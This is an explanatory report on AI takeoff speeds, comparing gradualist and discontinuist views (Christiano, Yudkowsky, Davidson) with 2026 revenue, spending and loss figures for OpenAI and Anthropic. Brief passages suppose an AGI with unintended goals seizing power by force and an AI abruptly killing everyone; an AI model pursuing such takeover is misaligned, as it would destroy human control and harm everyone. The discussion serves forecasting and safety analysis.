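# Whether large AI revenue before AGI is compatible with a later fast takeoff

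## What the two takeoff views claim

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a limited effect on the world to having an overwhelming one. Among researchers who expect a takeoff, gradualists think weaker AI systems will have nearly as large an effect shortly before human-level systems arrive, so the arrival will continue a visible trend. Discontinuists expect AI to cross a threshold and become far more capable than people would have predicted from earlier systems and their revenue.

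The dispute was mostly theoretical until companies began selling AI on a large scale. By autumn 2026, their combined annualized revenue from chat and coding systems exceeded $100 billion, and few people thought human-level AI existed yet. Gradualists had predicted large revenue from weaker systems. Discontinuists reply that such revenue does not rule out a later jump.

### AGI, capability and impact

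Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system, or a set of systems, that can do virtually all cognitive work at least as well as human professionals. This definition follows Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson counts part of a job as cognitive if someone could do it remotely or if the human brain does it. A plumber's job includes a good deal of cognitive work, such as working out where a leak is, choosing a plan, and deciding from second to second what to do next.

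Davidson also separates capability takeoff (how fast AI's abilities improve as they approach and pass the human level) from impact takeoff (how fast AI's effect on the world grows). A fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can be faster than the other. Regulation, safety concerns and other bottlenecks could keep a highly capable system out of most of the economy for decades. Impact takeoff could also be faster than capability takeoff if each generation of AI spreads faster than the last. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation prevents AI from having almost any economic effect until an AGI with goals its makers never intended takes power by force.

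Economic statistics measure AI's impact and can be a poor measure of its capabilities. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labor raises world output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed, because cognitive labor can't replace physical inputs such as the materials in a house. He also warns that dangerous capabilities may exist long before economic signs of them appear.

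### The four-year test

The usual dividing line between slow and fast takeoff comes from Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend). In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that slow takeoff is more likely, because someone will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anyone builds AGI itself, and the worse version would already transform the world.

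His test uses world output, the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Otherwise, it is fast.

The word "complete" matters because a takeoff is slow only if a four-year doubling finishes before the first one-year doubling begins. If output starts at 100, rises to 119, 141, 168 and 200 over four years, and then reaches 400 in the fifth, the takeoff is slow. If it instead rises to 103, 106, 109 and 113, and then reaches 226, the takeoff is fast. Output still more than doubles over the last four years, but only because of the one-year doubling at the end. World output currently takes about a quarter of a century to double, so even a slow takeoff would involve faster world growth than anyone alive has seen.

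Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for historical cases that would count as fast if the test applied to periods of any length. A case qualifies if a doubling occurs with no earlier doubling over a period four times as long. He found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC. The older one coincides with the beginning of agriculture, and the records for it are sparse. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify.

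Davidson turns the same idea into a sliding scale by dividing each doubling time by the next. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. The five doublings since 1913 all had ratios below 2. For AI, he guessed there would be a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, near his threshold for fast, and put the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20%.

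Christiano expects growth to become explosive eventually, just as his opponents in this debate expect AI to become overwhelmingly powerful. They disagree about whether, before that happens, AI that is merely very powerful will have changed the world.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known discontinuist, objects to how Christiano frames the other side. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their exchange, he says he mainly expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI abruptly kills everyone, so economists would never record a year of explosive growth. He accepts Christiano's test only if an AI consuming the solar system within days would count as the first one-year doubling. On that condition, he is willing to argue that no four-year doubling will come first.

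Some people expect neither kind of takeoff. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra describes skeptics who think that AI able to automate scientific research would speed that research up only modestly, or just keep it from stagnating.

### How fast and how smooth

Writers on takeoff have often merged its speed, meaning whether the change takes years, months or days, with its smoothness, meaning whether AI's abilities stay on their earlier trend or jump away from it. The literature calls such a jump a discontinuity. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (Martin and Eth, 2021) defines it as a very large and very sudden gain in capability, far quicker than the previous trend would imply. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures jumps in years of past progress. If a score has been rising by 2 points a year and one new system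 adds 20, that is a ten-year discontinuity. Discontinuities of more than ten years seem to be rare in the history of technology, at least on measures that people care about.

A takeoff can be fast without any jump. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points beside it, but skiing down would still be very dangerous.

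Inconsistent vocabulary adds to the confusion. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as Kokotajlo summarizes it, used "slow" for decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. Bostrom was also measuring a different period, from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's test could be over in a few years. Cotra likewise says that on the slow view generally, the world would still become unrecognizable within years of science being automated.

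Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, complains that the label suggests a long wait when the wait may be shorter. In a smooth takeoff, people use AI to develop AI throughout, which should make the process finish sooner. Davidson agrees on the direction of this effect. For a given difficulty of building AGI, a faster takeoff means AGI arrives later, because weaker systems helped less with its development.

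Combining the two distinctions gives four cases. The columns separate the cases by Christiano's test on world output, and the rows by the path of AI's capabilities.

| | Slow: passes the four-year test | Fast: fails the four-year test |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Each generation of AI does more of the world's work than the last, and output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. | AI abilities climb steeply along a continuous curve, and the most powerful systems arrive before the economy has had time for a four-year doubling. |
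| With a jump | One system leaps far past its predecessors, but regulation and shortages of equipment let it into the economy so gradually that a four-year doubling still comes first. | Life and growth look fairly ordinary until one system crosses a threshold and overwhelms everything within days or months. |

Gradualists argue for a slow, smooth takeoff, discontinuists for a fast one with a jump, and others for one that is fast but smooth. This third group expects a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which yields better AI, which speeds up the research further. Cotra cites the takeoff model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as one in which capability grows rapidly but smoothly.

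Hardly anyone argues for a slow takeoff with a jump, although the bottlenecks that Davidson lists could produce one. Martin and Eth draw a similar grid, but they replace the four-year test in the table above with whether there is an intelligence explosion (a feedback loop that drives progress close to vertical). They also chart the views of Yudkowsky, Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson and a generic skeptic, and none of the four combines a jump with no intelligence explosion.

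### From blog debate to revenue

The argument goes back to 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it on a blog. Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, and Yudkowsky expected it to take between a few hours and a few years. Alexander recounts the history in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Hanson had thought that the first human-like AIs would be uploaded human brains, and his version lost support as machine learning advanced much faster than brain uploading. Christiano's 2018 essay revived the gradualist case in a new form, though he still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. On September 14, 2021, Yudkowsky commented on that essay live in a chat channel, passage by passage, and the two then argued directly. In 2023 Christiano restated the disagreement in terms of revenue. He argued that slow takeoff implies general AI systems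 will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth turns explosive, that fast takeoff implies a smaller sum, and that the revenue already coming in was therefore evidence about which view is right.

Revenue was an attractive measure because the four-year test can only be settled very late. Neither side expects AI to change total world output much until explosive growth is close. World output is around $100 trillion a year, so AI sales of $100 billion are only 0.1% of it, too little to notice in growth statistics but easy to see in company accounts. Revenue therefore provides an early, measurable sign of how useful AI systems are before AGI, which is what the two camps disagree about.

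It is only a sign, though, and people often quote neighboring figures as if they were the same thing. Take an invented company that sells a coding assistant. Its sales rise by $50 million every month, from $50 million in January to $600 million in December:

- Revenue for the year is $3.9 billion.
- Run rate, the latest month multiplied by twelve, is $7.2 billion. The company has not earned this sum and will earn it over the next year only if sales hold.
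- Profit is negative. The company spent $5 billion on staff and rented computers, so it lost $1.1 billion.
- Investment is $10 billion, which shareholders put in to build a data center. It reflects what they expect the company to earn later.
- Value to users is $9 billion, if that is what the programming time saved was worth to the customers. They gained $5.1 billion beyond what they paid.

These figures don't determine how much the company adds to world output, which could vary widely for the same $3.9 billion of revenue. If the customers' programmers use the time they save to write an extra $9 billion worth of software, world output rises by about $9 billion. It hardly rises at all if the customers merely replaced another tool that did the same job at the same price.

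Open Philanthropy's summary of Davidson's report gives a rough estimate that AI would have to add about $500 billion a year to output to have automated 1% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earn for doing them. The summary notes that the output AI adds may exceed its market size. Davidson measures takeoff from the point where AI could automate 20% of those tasks, which would add roughly $10 trillion a year if companies used AI wherever it was profitable. His median estimate for the time from 20% to 100% was three years.

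### What depends on the answer

Takeoff speed matters in practice largely because it affects whether the world gets a warning. Alexander writes that in a slow takeoff, people can see that something enormous is under way before the situation becomes desperate, so they have time to test AIs slightly below the human level and to involve governments. In a sudden takeoff, the conventional view may still be that transformative AI is thirty years away just before it arrives, and safety researchers have to prepare everything in advance, without trial and error. Davidson adds that the most useful safety work probably needs systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. A faster takeoff leaves less time to work with such systems.

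Takeoff speed also affects what kind of world AGI arrives in. Several years of powerful pre-AGI systems could change geopolitics or the balance between attack and defense in computer security, and plans made for today's world might be useless. Power would probably also be more widely distributed, because a slow takeoff gives AI progress time to spread between companies and countries. Cotra's example is a country with a six-month lead in AI. If six months of AI progress converts into centuries of progress in weapons, that country can probably impose its will on everyone else.

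Yudkowsky doubts that seeing AGI approach would help much. In the 2021 exchange he pointed to Covid, whose waves were fairly predictable locally, and complained that governments were not rushing to build more vaccine factories once the rich countries had mostly got their own doses. If he is right about how institutions behave, the world could be poorly prepared even after years of fast-growing AI revenue had given plenty of warning.

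## What AI companies earn and spend

OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) together account for the run rate of over $100 billion. Until October 2026, outsiders knew their finances only from announcements and leaks. Anthropic then published a prospectus, the document US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public, and listed on the Nasdaq on November 19. OpenAI has postponed its own listing to 2027, so most of its recent figures come from investor presentations that unnamed sources described to reporters.

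### Run rates and booked revenue

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, puts the combined run rate at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. The total is based partly on press reports.

OpenAI's reported annualized revenue jumped and then fell back in the autumn, for reasons that had little to do with its sales. On September 29, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the figure was nearing $70 billion. On October 8, her *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) put it at $50 billion. The Financial Times gave the lower figure the same day, based on documents OpenAI had shared with investors.

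Two news reports explain the mistake differently. According to Mint's *OpenAI's revenue run rate is $20 billion lower than reported*, most of the gap arose when someone tried to restate OpenAI's sales using Anthropic's accounting method. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) gives a simpler explanation: investors took the $40 billion reported in August and added the 70% growth that OpenAI had told them about. But that 70% covered the whole third quarter, and the run rate at the end of June was about $29 billion. Growth of 70% from there gives about $50 billion at the end of September, so the $40 billion figure already included part of that growth.

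| Company | Date | Run rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023 | $2 billion | Company statement |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6 billion | Company statement |
| OpenAI | End of 2025 | over $20 billion | Company statement |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | over $40 billion | Press reports |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | about $50 billion | Documents for investors, via the Financial Times |
| OpenAI | End of November 2026 | about $50 billion | Wall Street Journal report |
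| Anthropic | Start of 2025 | about $1 billion | You and Bye |
| Anthropic | End of 2025 | about $9 billion | You and Bye |
| Anthropic | End of March 2026 | about $30 billion | You and Bye, who report that it more than tripled in the quarter |
| Anthropic | End of July 2026 | about $65 billion | Unnamed source |
| Anthropic | September 30, 2026 | about $71 billion | Prospectus |
| Anthropic | October 31, 2026 | about $81 billion | Prospectus |

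None of these figures is audited. Anthropic states in its prospectus that nobody has independently verified its run rate. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) explains that the company multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13, then adds twelve times its monthly subscription fees. One busy month of usage can therefore inflate the run rate. The total can also include fees from customers whom Anthropic later finds breaking its rules.

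Booked revenue is lower than run rate and more reliable. Anthropic booked $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. US rules require an outside audit of the annual accounts in a prospectus, but not of later quarterly figures. Anthropic booked $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17 billion in the third quarter. The gap between run rate and booked revenue widens when sales grow quickly, and Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate about twice what it had booked that year.

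OpenAI booked $6.7 billion in the second quarter and about $10 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure comes from an unnamed person quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Together the two companies booked about $27 billion that quarter, a rate of about $108 billion a year, so the claim of more than $100 billion a year narrowly holds under the stricter measure.

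Anthropic's run rate then rose by $10 billion in October, although the company warned investors that growth would slow, perhaps sharply. OpenAI's run rate, by contrast, was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections.

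### What customers pay for

Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. Most of its revenue comes from usage fees, which it charges per token (a small unit of text or code that a model processes), according to *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). It also sells subscriptions such as Pro and Max. At the end of September, about 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025.

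Coding tools drove much of this growth. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) singles out Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software. Programmers can pay for Claude Code through usage fees or a subscription, so the split between the two doesn't show how much it earns. Usage fees also come from other firms that access Claude through their own software, including firms that sell coding tools built on it.

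OpenAI started with consumers and still has about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers. They make up only 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, now says that businesses provide most of its revenue. OpenAI also began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August its advertising revenue was on course for $1 billion a year, according to the Russian report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

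The mix of revenue matters for the takeoff debate because some kinds are better evidence than others that AI is useful. A firm that pays by the token for code is buying work it might otherwise have paid a programmer to do. An advertiser is paying for the attention of ChatGPT's users, and would do so even if the model never improved.

### What the totals miss and count twice

Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud providers differently. If a bank spends $100 on a model through Amazon's cloud service and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic's method counts the full $100 as revenue. On some sales of this kind, OpenAI counts only its own share, which would be $80. Adding the two companies' totals therefore mixes two measures, and OpenAI's total would be somewhat larger under Anthropic's method.

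Adding together the revenue of several AI companies can count the same spending more than once. If a startup sells a coding assistant for $100 and pays Anthropic $70 for the model inside it, the two firms together report $170 of revenue, but the customer spent only $100. Amazon's cloud revenue likewise includes what Anthropic pays for computing power, and Anthropic covers part of that bill with money from its own customers.

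Some of the money invested in AI companies also goes back to the investors as payment for cloud computing. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, and Google has committed up to $40 billion. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google over the coming years. Ehsan points out that this makes it hard to tell how much of the demand for cloud computing would exist without the investments. The arrangement inflates Anthropic's own revenue less, because that revenue comes from its customers.

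The revenue totals also leave out a great deal of use. AI companies earn nothing when their own engineers use their models to write code or run experiments. Over a billion people use ChatGPT each week without paying, and a paying customer may get far more from the product than it costs. A firm that runs a freely available model on its own machines may pay no AI developer at all, though the AI still does the work. The ynet article *האוויר יצא מהבועה* (2026) reports that Pinterest told investors it had cut the cost of certain operations by more than 92% by using open models trained on its own data.

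AI products from larger technology companies are also missing, and their earnings are hard to separate from the companies' other sales. Google's managers admit that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot don't yet bring in as much advertising money as ordinary search links. Google's AI products could therefore spread quickly and lower its revenue, at least for a while.

Revenue probably understates how much people use AI and gain from it. It is a better guide to how much customers will pay two particular companies.

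### Revenue as a share of world output

Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year in October and OpenAI's at $50 billion a year in November. Together that is about $131 billion a year, or about 0.11% of world output, which the International Monetary Fund estimates at roughly $120 trillion a year.

This percentage compares sizes and doesn't measure AI's contribution to output, which could be much larger or smaller. World output counts only final goods and services, so if a bank buys $1 million of tokens, the purchase is counted only through what the bank sells to its customers.

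$131 billion is about a quarter of the $500 billion that Open Philanthropy's summary of Davidson's report associates with automating 1% of cognitive tasks. It would have to grow at least 75-fold to reach the tens of trillions of dollars that Christiano expects before growth turns explosive. Both camps therefore have to explain a business that has grown very fast but is still very small compared with the world economy.

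### Capital expenditure

Companies are spending far more on AI than they earn from it. Most of this spending is capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and chips. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion in 2025, by the Financial Times's count. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks changes in their plans for 2026, which totaled at least $640 billion in January, $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. By October, the four companies had already spent over $515 billion. The small cut that month came from Microsoft, which lowered its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so the cut is weak evidence about demand.

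Large technology companies used to pay for construction out of their earnings with plenty left over. The combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) of Google, Meta and Amazon fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which draws on the Financial Times. Microsoft's was still positive. Bank of America estimates that capital expenditure by the large cloud companies could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their cash flow would cover, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

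A data center earns money for years, so comparing $730 billion of spending directly with $131 billion of revenue overstates AI's losses. If the equipment lasts five years on average, the 2026 purchases have to bring in about $146 billion a year just to recover their cost, before electricity, staff or profit. That is still more than OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue. But the four companies also use their data centers for search, advertising and ordinary cloud customers, and some of the new capacity already has paying users. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39% in the year to the third quarter, and Google's grew 103%.

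### The developers' losses

*Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but an operating loss of only $693 million. Of the net loss, $72.4 billion was a change on paper. Anthropic had raised money partly through notes that convert into shares. As its valuation rose, the shares it owed became more valuable, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. The operating loss leaves this effect out.

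The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable because it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out over those six months. This is a little generous, since Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but lost $567 million in the third, when it was profitable only by a measure it defines itself. Still, Anthropic is now near breaking even, after losing $8.1 billion on its operations in 2025.

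OpenAI is losing money. Its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, and it lost more than a dollar for each dollar of sales. The Financial Times puts the third-quarter loss at about $13.5 billion, including stock-based pay. OpenAI expects to use about $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. It used about $8 billion in 2025.

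Anthropic has also committed to large future spending on computing. Published totals are $441 billion in Tully (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, more than $600 billion in *Anthropic's IPO*, and roughly $800 billion in Mowshowitz. They presumably differ because they include different contracts. Even the lowest total is more than five years of revenue at October's rate, and Anthropic must pay for much of the capacity whether or not it uses it.

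### Spending as a forecast

Spending on this scale is evidence of what managers and investors expect AI to earn. They would have ordered the same chips and signed the same contracts even if their forecasts were wrong, so the spending doesn't prove that today's systems are worth that much to anyone. Revenue is evidence of present value, because it comes from customers who have already decided that the product was worth paying for.

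Estimates of what AI companies are worth vary widely. The research firm New Constructs valued Anthropic at $150 billion in October, and the following month investors bought its shares at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. OpenAI lowered its target for a funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion because too few investors were interested, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*.

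High spending also doesn't clearly favor either side of the takeoff debate. Someone who expects steady growth in sales has reason to build data centers now, and so does someone who expects a sudden leap in AI capabilities and wants to own the computers when it comes. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan built around AI that improves AI, in which the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Investors who believe that claim are paying partly for AI systems that don't exist yet.

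OpenAI expects its revenue to triple from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. If sales stayed at their November rate, it would earn less than half of the 2027 figure.

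## The gradualist case: weaker systems earn first, and earnings bring investment

Christiano roughly predicted fast-growing sales from AI that still falls well short of AGI. He argued that AI should earn money before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful, and that those earnings should make it harder for any single project to jump ahead.

### Why weaker systems should earn money

The argument about earnings has four premises, which Christiano set out in his 2018 essay:

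1. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI will be nearly as useful.
3. Developers design AI to be useful, so its usefulness will rise fairly smoothly.
4. Anyone who could profit from the weaker version will build it without waiting for the stronger one.

Hardly anyone disputes that worse systems come before better ones, but the time between them may be short. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, built at the University of Chicago. An almost-working reactor existed for about an hour before it. Weaker AI can earn large sums first only if it arrives months or years before the stronger system.

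The claim about usefulness is more controversial. Christiano thinks it has usually held throughout the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He thinks the best argument against it is the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, whose brains are similar even though only humans build power stations. If an AI slightly below AGI were as far behind it in ability as chimps are behind humans, nobody would pay much for it, and takeoff would probably be fast.

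He answers that evolution favored animals that left more offspring, not useful ones, and that the ability to do science was close to a fluke. AI developers want systems that do valuable work. If general problem-solving ability is very valuable, they will accept high costs or slow speeds to get it early, while systems with it are still weak. Yudkowsky replies that a small change in brain design still had enormous effects, so AI developers could stumble on a similar change.

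Today's revenue supports Christiano here. Businesses pay tens of billions of dollars a year for systems that fall short of AGI, so these systems are much more useful than chimps. But his premise concerns AI only slightly below AGI, and nobody knows how far below it today's systems are.

The premise about profit is meant to ensure that someone builds the weaker system early enough to matter. Suppose a developer can raise enough money to train an AGI that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone else to raise half as much and train a system that would merely transform the world, because they would earn enormous profits for those six months. The argument works only if half the money buys a system nearly as good. If an essential ability appears only above some threshold, the cheaper system might earn very little.

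Christiano answers several other arguments for a jump in the same way. Powerful AI may spread through the economy much faster than today's AI, but intermediate systems will spread at intermediate speeds. AI that is mediocre at improving itself will exist before AI that is great at it. And by the time AI replaces the last people in some process, they will be adding little to its output, so output won't jump suddenly when they are replaced. These answers establish an order of events, but they imply a slow takeoff only if the intermediate stages last long enough for people to use the systems.

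### When AI overtakes human researchers

In his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano gave a reason, based on the pace of AI research, to expect the intermediate stages to last. Human researchers already improve AI at some pace, which he would measure by how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls. AI systems add little to this pace at first, and then more. When they overtake human researchers, they are by definition improving AI only about as fast as the humans are.

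He found it strange to think that AI would overtake people only once it could double its own capability in ten seconds, since an AI that took a year to do so would already match the human researchers. He compared this to human culture, which should have overtaken biological evolution when the two were equally fast, rather than when culture became infinitely fast.

Suppose people produce 100 units of research progress a year, and AI adds 10 units in the first year and doubles its contribution each year after that. Total progress over the first six years is then 110, 120, 140, 180, 260 and 420 units. AI overtakes people between the fourth year, when it adds 80 units, and the fifth, when it adds 160, and the total rises by 44%. Progress speeds up, but it doesn't multiply by ten in any single year.

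Christiano guessed that at the crossover AI would take about a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as impactful. Later doublings would come faster. He imagined AI doubling the speed of the whole field, doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to twelve months (6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on). His argument therefore makes it unlikely that AI would go from having little impact to completing a takeoff in a few days, but the takeoff could still finish within a year of AI first doubling the speed of research.

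Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the pace of AI progress well enough to say when AI matched it. He also compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, where a tiny improvement makes a huge difference. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, but grows without limit if it leads to 1.001.

The comparison to a nuclear chain reaction is weaker on speed than it appears. A reaction with a factor of 1.001 grows by only 0.1% per generation, but it grows quickly because each generation of neutrons is so brief. Training a large AI model currently takes weeks or months. Yudkowsky's point would be much stronger if AI could improve itself without long training runs.

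Christiano made one large exception. He thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, and then one day changed their minds. The smooth crossover depends on developers using each generation of AI as it arrives.

### Products worth $100 billion

Christiano also argued that if an overwhelmingly powerful AI system could appear without warning, then products that earn $100 billion a year should appear without warning too. There are many more chances for AI to leap ahead in some ordinary line of business than to take over the world, so people should see commercial leaps first.

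So far, AI companies' revenue has not made a leap of that size. OpenAI's revenue run rate climbed over several years. Anthropic's grew about eightyfold in 22 months, which is closer to a leap, but it still passed through the intermediate levels.

Christiano was much less accurate about how fast revenue would grow. In 2021 he discussed Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and guessed that its value would quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually. Five doublings from $10 million would bring it to $320 million a year. Anthropic, which owes much of its growth to coding tools, booked $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Yudkowsky had said that he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two. Because his view allowed both outcomes, rapid sales growth is only weak evidence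 against it.

He also had a reason to expect no commercial warning. A dangerous prototype, unlike most products, doesn't need customers or a regulator's approval. Christiano's inference from the absence of $100 billion products therefore works best in lightly regulated businesses such as software. This makes the gradual growth of coding revenue better evidence than, say, the slow arrival of self-driving cars.

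### How earnings bring investment

Gradualists also argue that when an AI product sells well, its maker and outside investors have reason to put more money into the next one. That money pays for chips and researchers, who find the easy improvements first. Further gains then take more work and computing power, so a small project is unlikely to find a huge improvement that everyone else has missed. A developer can still get ahead, but only slightly or at great expense.

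Christiano used this reasoning to explain AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the world's best Go players. Yudkowsky regarded AlphaGo as a break in the trend. Christiano replied that Go programming had been a small field, in which one person could write one of the best programs, and that DeepMind was the first large laboratory to take the problem seriously. A field can make that change only once. Christiano expected AGI to come from an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars, where no neglected problem of similar value would remain.

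Christiano estimated spending on AI research and development (R&D) at around $10 billion a year in 2021, with about $100 billion for computer hardware. Yudkowsky asked whether hundreds of billions would be enough to prevent any project from getting far ahead of the others. Christiano agreed that it would be hard to get ahead in an industry investing that much, though it could still happen.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was an awkward case for him. He estimated that it sold chips at a tenfold markup because rivals were so far behind. He answered that the lead had been worth little until recently, because few people bought the chips, and that competition would eventually reduce the markup.

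Anthropic's finances show some of the mechanism. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) analyzes Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, of which only $2.38 billion went on serving customers. By the article's estimate, at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, up from $1.20 billion a year earlier.

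Customers can now cover much of the cost of developing AI. Anthropic earned $0.40 for each dollar it spent on computing in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that the company's second-quarter revenue rose 1,368% in a year, while its computing and infrastructure costs rose 300%. This success has also attracted far more investment than the company has used. Mowshowitz notes that before going public it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand.

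Anthropic is currently limited by computing power rather than money. It told investors that it has consistently had more demand than computing power, and it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. This delay somewhat weakens the gradualist mechanism, because if one company made a major discovery, its rivals could raise money within weeks but might wait a year or more for the chips. However, AI companies now have more than one chip supplier. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and AMD as well as Nvidia, so Nvidia's competitors have narrowed its lead at least enough to win a major customer.

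The figures also show that a company may put research ahead of sales. Anthropic used about two-thirds of its computing budget for research and other internal work. Revenue paid for part of that research, but Anthropic could have sold more if it had given customers a larger share of its chips.

### Davidson's model of takeoff

Davidson's 2023 report turns the connection between investment and progress into numbers. He measures progress by the effective compute in the largest training run, which he calculates as follows:

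**effective compute = software efficiency × computing power per dollar × dollars spent**

If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result, software efficiency has doubled. Better chips raise the computing power per dollar. If software efficiency, computing power per dollar and spending all double, effective compute rises eightfold.

Davidson then asks how much more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks. A task counts only if companies would profit from handing it to AI and could make the necessary changes within a year. His *Takeoff speeds report* also distinguishes performing a task from automating it. AI can automate a task only when there are enough chips to run the copies needed to replace everyone doing the work.

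His best guess is that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20% system, but he considers anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. The evidence he uses is weak, as he says himself, and it points in different directions:

- GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had a training run about 300 times bigger than its predecessor's. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which implies a factor of about 90,000.
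- People with 10% bigger brains score about 5 points higher on IQ tests. Stretched a very long way, this suggests that a brain ten times bigger would be worth about 120 points, enough to cross the gap. A model ten times bigger might need 100 times as much training.
- Automating part of a job is difficult, because its tasks depend on each other. AI that can usefully take over a few tasks may therefore be nearly good enough to take over the whole job, which narrows the gap.

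The brain comparison places intelligence on a single scale. AI can be far better at some tasks than at others, so it might automate 20% of work long before it can do everything. AI revenue today is concentrated in coding, which fits this uneven pattern and favors a wider gap between those two points. But coding is a large part of AI research, and AI that is unusually good at it would cross the gap more quickly.

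Davidson first estimates how fast people would cross the gap without help from AI. He assumes that once AI can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, companies and governments "wake up" to its potential and invest much more. The world's spending on AI computing then doubles about every three years, and the share of that computing used in the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a limit. Effective compute grows about 5-fold a year at first and about 2.5-fold a year once the share stops rising. At these rates, takeoff lasts about eight years. A more careful version with extra bottlenecks gives twelve years.

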